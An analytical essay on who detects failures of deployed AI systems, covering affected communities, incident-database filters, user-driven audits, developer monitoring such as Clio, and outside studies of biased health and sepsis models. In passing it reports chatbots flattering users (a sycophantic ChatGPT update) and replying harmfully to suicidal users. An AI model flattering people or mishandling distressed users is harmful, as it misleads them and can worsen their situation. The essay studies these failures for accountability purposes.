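# Affected communities as the first detectors of failures in deployed AI

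## Who is affected and what it takes to detect a failure

Police forces use AI to search for faces, employers use it to score applicants, and banks use it to score borrowers. The people affected have often never seen the system and may not know it exists. When it fails, they are harmed, and they sometimes notice the failure before anyone who built or runs the system does. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by systematically collecting records of their failures. AI still lacks the institutions to do the same, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a lot depends on who notices a failure and whether anyone else hears of it.

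In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Someone had been defrauding banks around Fargo, and a face search had produced her name. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile) reports that the software came from Clearview AI, a startup that has gathered billions of photos from websites and social media. Police in neighbouring West Fargo used it to search for the face on a fake ID and passed the result to Fargo's detectives. Lipps spent more than five months in jail and was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She has since sued the city of Fargo and a detective (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*), and the city has asked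 the court to dismiss the suit (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

In this case, Clearview is the developer, the organisation that built the system. West Fargo's police department is the deployer, the organisation that put it to use on other people. Whoever typed in the search is the user, the person who operates the system directly. Lipps is the affected person, someone who is acted on by a system or reached by its output without having chosen to operate it. Affected people who share a place, a trait, a job or a situation, and who can compare experiences, form an affected community.

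Fargo's detectives are harder to classify, because they never used the software themselves but acted on its output. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of AI failures, built mostly from news reports. In June 2026 its *Angela Lipps* page listed Fargo's police as the deployer and gave the developer as unknown, although West Fargo's police had already named Clearview to CNN. Even in a case this simple, it takes some work to establish who had which role.

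### Where the line between user and non-user blurs

Lipps had no contact with the software, but many affected people do have some. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), which proposes software to help with the impact assessments that EU law requires, gives the example of an automated passport gate. The immigration officer who oversees the gate counts as its user, and the passenger counts as an "AI subject", even though the passenger is the one standing in front of it. The proposal classifies such contact by whether it is active or passive, intended or unintended, and informed or uninformed, and by whether the person can check or change the output. The last criterion matters most for detecting failures, because a person who cannot see an output cannot easily tell that it is wrong.

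In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a hiring manager receives a suitability score for each applicant, has been trained to interpret it, and is free to ignore it. Applicants learn only whether they will get an interview. Those who fill in the online form used to produce the score have operated the system in a limited sense, but they did not choose it and never see the score, so it seems right to count them as affected.

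Patients are in a similar position, except that a doctor stands between them and the system. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) calls the physician a decision maker and the patient a decision subject, and describes decision makers as buffers who protect more vulnerable people from bad recommendations. This protection depends on the decision maker having reasons to take the subject's side, and the paper notes that in some settings those reasons are missing. Children are even further removed from the system. According to *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), they often encounter systems that grade them, measure classroom engagement or assess child-protection risk only through adults and institutions, and may have no meaningful way to challenge the decision.

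Systems also affect people indirectly, through the behaviour of their users. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that conversations with sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree with users, leave those users surer that they were in the right and less willing to mend a quarrel. The relative they quarrelled with is then worse off because of a conversation that relative never saw.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can affect bystanders more directly. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants in small grid worlds and found that helping one person could reduce what a bystander was able to do. This happened in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and capability. Grid worlds are much simpler than real settings, so these figures are a poor guide to how often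 it happens in an office. But the effect requires no malice or malfunction, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

"User" and "affected person" are best understood as roles people have in a particular event. An officer who runs a face search may be denied a loan later the same day because of a credit model.

### Incidents, near misses and individual reports

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm to people, property or the environment. "Implicated" is deliberately a fairly weak word, since the system need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask the database's editors to judge whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Lipps's arrest counts as an incident under this test. Detectives made serious mistakes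 of their own, but without the match they would have had little reason to look at a woman in Tennessee.

A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. A worker might cut the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, or a bank clerk might stop a customer from wiring money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event is usually not a near miss, because a built-in safeguard worked.

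Conventions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The database includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) does too, but notes that no consensus definition of an incident had emerged by July 2025. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The laws have their own definitions, which are mostly narrower.

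An individual report is one person's account of a bad experience with a named system. It may be a complaint to a company or a form on a website, and it may never have reached a journalist. The AI Incident Database uses "report" differently, to mean any source document attached to an incident, so the six sources it holds on Lipps's arrest count as six reports of one event.

### Noticing, tracing and showing a pattern

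Detecting a failure can mean noticing a harm, tracing it to an AI system, or showing that it is part of a pattern. Different people often do these things, sometimes years apart.

Lipps could tell something was wrong as soon as the marshals arrived, but tracing the failure to its source took far longer. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's police chief learned only in March 2026, eight months after the arrest, that the match had come from West Fargo's software and not from the state database his department normally used. That same week, his department said that it had used the right safeguards. If the chief did not know which system had produced the match, Lipps had little chance of identifying it from a cell in Tennessee.

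A person harmed by a failure needs other people's cases to show that it is part of a pattern. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler count fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. They recall that when the American Civil Liberties Union sued over one of these arrests in 2021, defenders of the technology called it an isolated mistake. Fourteen cases are some evidence against that claim, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches police ran.

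Developers monitor a known system for harm, whereas affected people notice a harm and have to trace it to a system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers monitor deployed systems. Automated classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, and slower monitors review the logs afterwards. The paper cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This shows gaps in the monitors, but the people who reported incidents may have been insiders or users of the services.

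Sidhu and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that some harms with diffuse effects may be invisible to developers and deployers, so detecting them depends entirely on reports from affected individuals. But when a harm is spread thinly over many people, each of them is also unlikely to notice it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI harms into tangible ones, which an observer can verify, and intangible ones, which nobody can observe directly, and regards tangible harms as inherently easier to detect. A slightly worse credit score is much less tangible than a jail cell, at least to the person who has it. Diffuse harms may therefore go unnoticed by both developers and the people affected, unless someone gathers the cases and compares them.

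### Six filters between a harm and a public record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass in turn to reach a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Their "detection" is close to noticing, and their "attribution" is close to tracing. The funnel has no separate filter for showing a pattern.

At the detection stage, somebody must be able to perceive the harm. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. Each rejected borrower sees an ordinary refusal from a bank. No borrower has the money to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about the refusals, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

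Attribution fails when people can see a harm but not its cause. Suppose a man tells a flattering chatbot his side of a quarrel with his wife and afterwards refuses to apologise. She notices the refusal but blames him, not the chatbot.

A harm passes the recording filter only if someone creates a record of it and that record survives. Kimberlee Williams, one of the fourteen people on Yu and Wessler's list, spent six months in jail on Maryland warrants after an unnamed member of an email list for police and private investigators ran a face search and sent back her name. The bank investigator who passed her name to the police did not say who had run the search or how. Williams eventually learned of the match, but a case like hers could easily be recorded as ordinary mistaken identity. AI agents present the same difficulty. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly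 visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but these effects rarely came with notice to the third party or an identifier for the action that an outsider could cite.

A harm can also be recorded but never disclosed. For example, an employer might discover that its scoring tool marks down older applicants, switch the tool off and tell no one. Reporting a harm to the authorities may not make it public either, since the EU's AI Act makes some reports compulsory but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

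The AI Incident Database relies on contributors, most of whom submit articles they have come across, so the failures it records depend on what those people read. If a small newspaper reports that a family's benefits were wrongly stopped, but in a language none of the contributors read, the database may never record the case.

The last filter on reports that reach the database is its scope. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an aggregate study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events is recorded as an "issue", not an incident. The rule makes sense for a catalogue of events, but it means that a researcher who showed statistically that a welfare model wrongly flags single mothers, without naming an individual case, would add nothing to the count of incidents, even if the study were the best evidence of the pattern.

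Mengesha and colleagues put no pass rates on the filters, but they do say that the reporting biases "compound multiplicatively", and some invented figures show how severe that is. Let *N* be the number of harms, and let each *p* be the share of the harms reaching a filter that get through it. Then

entries = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

The table starts with 1,000 obvious harms and 1,000 harms from a subtle failure. A failure is subtle if a harmed person cannot readily notice it or cannot readily trace it to an AI system. Only the first two rates differ between the two cases.

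| Filter | Obvious: invented rate | Harms left | Subtle: invented rate | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 500 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 200 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

No single rate in the obvious column looks alarming, yet only 9 in 1,000 obvious harms become entries. For subtle harms, the expected number is below one. Someone who treated the database as a representative sample would conclude that obvious harms were twenty times as common as subtle ones, even though both columns start with 1,000 harms. A better database would not help much. Even if the last four filters were perfect, only 10 subtle harms would become entries, because the other 990 drop out before anyone has anything to record.

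Real figures of this sort are scarce, but Mengesha and colleagues offer one comparison. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user who had sought support. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, while they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year. Dividing one number by the other does not give a pass rate, because some entries summarise many conversations, a bad reply does not always lead to an injury, and the estimate applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, 12 entries would be a poor guide to the scale of the problem. The people harmed in these cases were users, who at least knew that they were talking to a machine.

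The right response to losses on this scale depends on whom one trusts to find failures. One approach is to rely on affected people, because they experience the harm first and nobody else may notice some harms. Another is to rely on developers and professional testers, who can examine the system itself and may find the fault before it hurts anyone. A third is to legally require developers and deployers to report the failures they know about.

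## The case for relying on affected people

The case for relying on affected people comes mainly from researchers who study algorithm audits, in which someone, usually an expert, tests an AI system for bias or other harm. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary users are "powerful in surfacing problematic machine behaviors" that experts miss, even when they don't know how the algorithm works. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed the auditing field and concluded that audits should directly involve the people a system is most likely to harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standing channel for these people to report their experiences.

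Together, these works give four reasons to expect affected people to find failures that others miss. They also give a moral reason to listen to affected people, which would hold even if experts could find every failure on their own.

### Why affected people might see more

Affected people see how a decision turns out. Suppose a bank's model wrongly scores a reliable borrower as a bad risk. The bank refuses her the loan, so it never learns that she would have repaid it, but she knows her own finances and has to live with the refusal. Professional auditors often lack this kind of information too. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors what they needed and could not get. Of these, 42% named reports of harm after a system's release, and 35% named access to people who had dealt with the system.

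Affected people also know the local context. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Anyone who attends a synagogue would spot this at once, but a tester thinking about race and gender had no particular reason to look for it. In another example, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon.

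People also use systems in conditions that no tester anticipated, and those conditions change over time. Dai and colleagues cite the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, which OpenAI withdrew after users complained. Cases like this show that the developer's tests missed something, but not that better tests would have missed it too. The strength of this reason for relying on affected people therefore depends on how much even better tests would miss.

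Finally, affected people have no product to protect. The head of internal audit at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that firms avoid investigating their own data because "we're going to find a problem" and would then have to fix it. Another interviewee, who ran an auditing company, said many legal teams thought ignorance gave them some protection. Four in five of the auditors they surveyed had recommended changes that nobody made. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) observe that companies often respond to algorithmic harm only when they face strong evidence and bad consequences for themselves.

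Harmed people may keep quiet out of shame or fear of losing a job, or they may have a motive to exaggerate. Small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They had money at stake, and their lawsuits failed. Affected people's reports are good leads, but someone still has to check them.

### The claim to be heard

Dai and colleagues base their moral argument on the idea that a government needs the continuing consent of the people it governs. Citizens must therefore be able to object to what the government is doing now and to withdraw their consent between elections. Most research on "democratic" AI studies what the public wants from a system before its release. Dai and colleagues argue that people must also be able to raise problems together after release, because those who interact with consequential systems "deserve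 for their concerns to be taken seriously" by the builders.

The analogy between affected people and citizens under a government is loose, since a company is not a government and a chatbot user who objects can usually close the account. But it fits non-users better. A defendant, for example, cannot opt out of the risk score a court uses to decide whether to release her before trial, so she is more like a citizen under a law than a customer. The moral argument is therefore strongest for people who never chose the system.

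The moral argument for listening to affected people does not show that they are good at finding failures, so someone could accept it and still leave detection to professionals. If a developer had a perfect test, the people its system harmed would still deserve a hearing, but nobody would need to rely on them to detect failures.

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) connects algorithm audits to older studies of discrimination in housing and employment, which researchers often ran with communities. Scholars have argued that those studies later drifted away from this approach. Algorithm auditors may be no better at keeping communities involved. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 41% of auditors called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two of the 46 who answered linked to any documentation of having done so.

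### What users have found in practice

Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for users detecting, investigating or making sense of a system's harmful behaviour during normal use. They collected 15 cases, starting with well-known ones that at least one of them already knew about and then searching news and social media with keywords drawn from these. They studied four in depth, chosen to differ in how much the users knew about algorithms, how much they worked together, and how spontaneous the effort was. Two concerned Twitter's automatic photo cropping, and the others concerned ratings on Yelp and on the hotel site Booking.com.

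Researchers pieced together a typical sequence from discussion threads, news articles and earlier research. Someone stumbles on a problem and tells others, people propose explanations and test them, and sometimes the company changes the system. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site still scored it 2.5 out of 10. They couldn't talk to each other on the site, so each had to work this out separately and warn other guests in the text of a review. The site eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

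These cases show that users can find real faults, but not how often they do. Shen and colleagues searched for problems that somebody had noticed, so they could not have found the failures that everyone missed. They call the work "highly exploratory". The cases are also weaker evidence of what ordinary people can detect than they first appear. By Shen and colleagues' descriptions, nine of the 15 began with a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. These people came across the problem in everyday life, but many of them were unusually well prepared to recognise it.

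Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied what the crowd does after someone reports a problem. They collected 33,597 tweets about four cases and used a classifier to discard the irrelevant ones, which left 17,984. They sorted 1,800 of these by hand according to the role each tweet played, then trained a second classifier to sort the rest.

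Besides Twitter's cropping, the cases were ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labeled people's photos, often offensively; Portrait AI, an app that redrew selfies as old European paintings and often made people who weren't white look white; and Apple Card, a credit card that appeared to give husbands higher limits than their wives. In their tweets, people proposed explanations, supplied evidence, spread information ("amplification"), added background, or reacted emotionally ("escalation").

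| Case | Tweets | Participants | Share who tweeted more than once | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | 10,160 | 5.9% | Escalation (69%) |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | 2,286 | 13.7% | Evidence (52%) |
| Portrait AI | 1,440 | 1,226 | 10.3% | Evidence (73%) |
| Apple Card | 2,408 | 1,687 | 12.7% | Amplification (85%) |

Most participants tweeted only once. Very few tried to explain what was going wrong. Explanations made up 5.7% of tweets in the cropping case and under 0.5% in each of the others. The "evidence" figures also overstate the amount of auditing, because many people who posted their Portrait AI pictures were just sharing them. In a summary of the study, Kingsley (2023) adds that most Portrait AI users did not claim the app was biased, possibly because neither the news media nor celebrities had told them it might be.

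Li and colleagues think the single tweets still mattered, because together they attracted journalists, and three of the four cases led to some intervention. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that descriptive statistics from four cases cannot establish causes. The cases also suggest that attention depends little on the strength of the evidence. Nobody outside the bank could test Apple Card's algorithm directly, but the complaint came from a well-known programmer, Apple's co-founder joined in, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later, the regulator reported finding no illegal discrimination. Anyone could upload a photo to Portrait AI and see the result, but no celebrity took up the case. The developer added an apology to the app's description and promised to fix the problem "soon", but had not done so when Li and colleagues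 wrote.

### A standing channel for reports

Dai and colleagues concede that social media is good at surfacing only the kinds of problem that spread easily, and they point out that Shen and colleagues' own method depended on cases that were already high-profile. People share screenshots of a chatbot saying something absurd because they are funny, but a dull fault that harms a small group may never become known outside it. Dai and colleagues argue that people need a purpose-built channel, which they call aggregated individual reporting, so that a report can count without going viral.

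In the proposed process, people affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain results lead the administrator to act. In one of the researchers' hypothetical examples, a nonprofit collects reports from people who applied to a bank for a loan. If the reports show that the bank refuses financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate, the nonprofit starts gathering evidence for a discrimination case. The researchers have also proposed a statistical test for deciding when such reports are sufficient evidence.

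What reports can achieve depends heavily on who collects them. A company that collects reports on its own system has the most information and can fix the fault directly, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. A hospital that buys an AI product cannot rewrite it, but can press the supplier and change how staff use it. A regulator or charity may know nothing beyond what people report, and has to rely on publicity or the law. Charities also run out of money. Dai and colleagues cite the browser extension UberCheats as an example of an outside audit that disappeared.

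Most existing schemes do not meet this definition. Incident databases cover all AI systems at once, so adding up their entries gives rough counts of events but little information about how one system behaves. Procedures for disclosing flaws may take reports from individuals but don't necessarily combine them or tie any action to the result. Bounty programmes usually deal with one bug at a time, although Dai and colleagues allow for a rare exception.

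This difference in definitions matters in practice because a bank could answer every complaint without discovering that most of them came from the same neighbourhood. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the financial company concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from looking at the complaints together, even though academics who did so found worrying trends.

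They also acknowledge that reports may be biased, malicious or too few, and that developers may not act on them. They regard these weaknesses partly as empirical questions that only building and studying such a system can answer. That is reasonable, but it means the proposal is largely untested. They know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

### How much carries over to non-users

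Almost all of this evidence concerns users, who know that the system exists, see its output, and can often try it again with a different input. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the people most affected by housing assessments, child-welfare predictions and predictive policing have no access to the algorithm, and sometimes don't know that there is one. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that algorithms are "most harmful to people in places where it's the least visible".

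In some of Shen and colleagues' cases, the harmed person was arguably not a user, but a user discovered the harm. When Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", the man who noticed had uploaded pictures of his friends. His friends did not need to use the software for the error to be found, because someone who cared about them was using it. A loan officer has much less reason to question an applicant's low credit score.

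Non-users sometimes notice failures themselves. DeVrio and colleagues collected 96 cases in which people responded to algorithmic harm from systems they had no direct control over, with 169 responses in total. Amazon delivery drivers knew about the AI cameras in their vans and could tell when a camera penalised them for something that was safe or not their fault. School-leavers protested against the A-level grades an algorithm had given them, and the authorities replaced those grades with ones chosen by teachers. In both cases, people knew they were being assessed by a machine, had their own idea of the right answer, and could compare experiences with others in the same position.

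Where these conditions are missing, the argument is much weaker. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group founded by Buolamwini, gives two examples of harm on the page for its harm-reporting project. One is a tenant whose building's face recognition locks them out of their home. The other is a trans woman held in prison before trial because of a biased risk score. The tenant will notice the failure at the front door. The woman knows she is in prison, but she may not know about the score, and even if she does, she cannot tell from her own case that it is biased.

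People must trace a harm to a system before they can report it, so a reporting channel is not enough by itself. One remedy is to tell people when an algorithm is being used to assess them. Respondents to a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked a law requiring this second among 13 possible regulations. EU data protection law already includes such a requirement, but organisations do not always comply. A bank, for example, could include a notice and a link to a reporting form in every refusal letter.

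A refused borrower would learn from the notice that a model was involved, but not whether it was wrong. Combining reports could help non-users most here, because she would not have to prove anything about her own case. She could report a suspicion, and the administrator could check whether people like her were reporting unusually often. But this has not yet been shown for people in her position. Dai and some of her colleagues have studied reports on one real AI product, a medical note-taking tool, and those reports came from the clinicians who used it, not from the patients whose records it wrote.

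## The case for relying on developers and professional testers

A refused borrower knows her own finances, but she cannot tell from her own case how often the lender's system fails. That requires a count of everyone the system handled, including the people it treated well, who have no reason to report anything. To show unequal treatment, she would also need a comparison group, such as applicants with similar finances from another neighbourhood. And some failures are omissions. If a hospital's software never selects a patient for extra care, she gets no refusal letter to prompt a complaint.

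Combining reports, as Dai and colleagues propose, helps a little with rates and comparisons. It hardly helps with missing decisions, because people don't report something they don't know they missed. The people best placed to find these failures have the logs, the model or many people's records. They are mostly developers, deployers and researchers given access by either.

### How developers monitor their systems

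Developers' real-time classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, have to work quickly. Sidhu and colleagues explain that these classifiers pass the conversations they flag to slower ones, which can do more computation because nobody is waiting for their results. Later reviews of the logs can catch failures that the fast classifiers miss.

A classifier can only look for something that somebody has already defined. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns that nobody had anticipated in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that an AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups conversations whose summaries have similar meanings. A model gives each group a title and a description, and staff can browse the groups from broad subjects down to narrow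 ones. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Clustering conversations can expose abuse that is invisible in any single one. Anthropic's Clio tool grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be working together, and Anthropic removed them. Someone who landed on a web page stuffed with those keywords could hardly have discovered that the accounts were coordinated.

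Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to mistakes. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. The check is useful, but it treats the model's ratings as correct, so it cannot find mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

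### A number outsiders could not have produced

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is about 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

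Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this estimate. Dai and some of her colleagues tried something similar with posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and that someone watching the forum could have spotted this almost as it happened. But without usage data they could not say how common such use was.

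OpenAI's estimate is rough. The company warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the figures considerably, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. In a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,500 users in a million show signs of suicidal planning, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,485 real cases and 9,985 false ones. Only about 13% of its flags will be correct, and anyone who counted the flags would put the rate at 1.15% instead of the true 0.15%.

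The estimate also counts distressed users rather than bad replies, and many of these people would have been distressed without ChatGPT. OpenAI says that after its latest changes, replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards about 65% less often. It does not say how many such replies remained in real traffic, which would be the most useful number for someone looking for failures. The standards are also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who judged the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

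### Two faults that patients could not have noticed

Many US hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

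The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race. Cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for how sick a patient was, but hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors.

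To test for bias, they compared patients with the same score. If *R* is the score and *Y* is some outcome, the score is unbiased with respect to that outcome when

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

This means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. The equation was roughly true when *Y* was cost. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the equation was false when *Y* was health. A tester who checked the score only against costs, which the developer had trained it to predict, would have concluded that it was fair.

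A Black patient just below the threshold could not have known that healthier White patients had the same score. Doctors could enrol patients whom the score had not automatically selected, but this corrected only a small part of the bias.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to put improvements into a later version. The manufacturer had the data to find the bias, but outsiders were the first to compare the scores with health.

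The second case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group it could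 have helped most.

A patient whose sepsis the model missed would know that he had been very ill, but not that an alert should have sounded. Nurses would notice the false alarms, but somebody had to review the records to count the missed cases.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, which would reduce false alarms, was appropriate for doctors and nurses. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic, like the developer of the health-risk score, had tested its model against a convenient record and got a reassuring result.

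Later studies mostly support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and got an AUC of 0.65. Epic released a new version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

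These cases are good evidence for relying on professional testers, but weaker evidence for relying on developers. In both, researchers with access to a hospital's records found a fault that the developer had missed or not made public. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the algorithm's inputs and knew what it was predicting, which is unusual. They point out that researchers without this access can often document a disparity but have to guess at its cause.

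### Who reported the 38.3%

Sidhu and colleagues' figure of 38.3% for the share of AI cloud incidents that people reported comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Microsoft's internal records of hundreds of thousands of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. The people who reported incidents were "engineers and customers". The customers were users of Microsoft's AI services, often building their own products with them. The researchers do not say how many reports came from each group, or mention reports from affected non-users, such as a job applicant whom a customer's software had rejected.

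Most of the incidents were also of a kind that affected people would not report. Among the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including cases where a content filter let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

The finding is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on automated monitoring. People reported only 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the immaturity of the AI services, nearly half of which were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors can detect that a server has stopped responding, but not that it has returned a fluent wrong answer, and users were often the ones who reported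 bad output. Of the incidents the monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those raised by people.

The one clear advantage of monitors was that engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because the alerts often came with troubleshooting instructions. Monitors may also have improved since early 2024. The study shows that developers needed people to tell them about failures, but the people they heard from were their own staff and customers.

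### What the logs leave out

A chatbot's logs record its exchanges with users, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot show what people do after a conversation ends. In the earlier example of a man who quarrels with his wife and turns to a flattering chatbot, a developer using Clio might discover that thousands of users were getting the same sort of advice, which his wife could never find out. But to learn what happened to those users' spouses, the developer would have to ask them or link the logs to other records, as Obermeyer and colleagues linked risk scores to diagnoses and laboratory tests.

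The gaps in coverage also matter most for non-users. Clio's published results cover individuals who use Claude's website. They exclude business customers, which would probably include an employer that screened applicants with Claude. Anthropic includes some business traffic when it uses Clio for safety investigations, but it exempts certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose agreements prevent it from retaining their data. Clio is also poor at finding rare events because it detects patterns across many conversations, and one disastrous decision about one person would probably not form a cluster.

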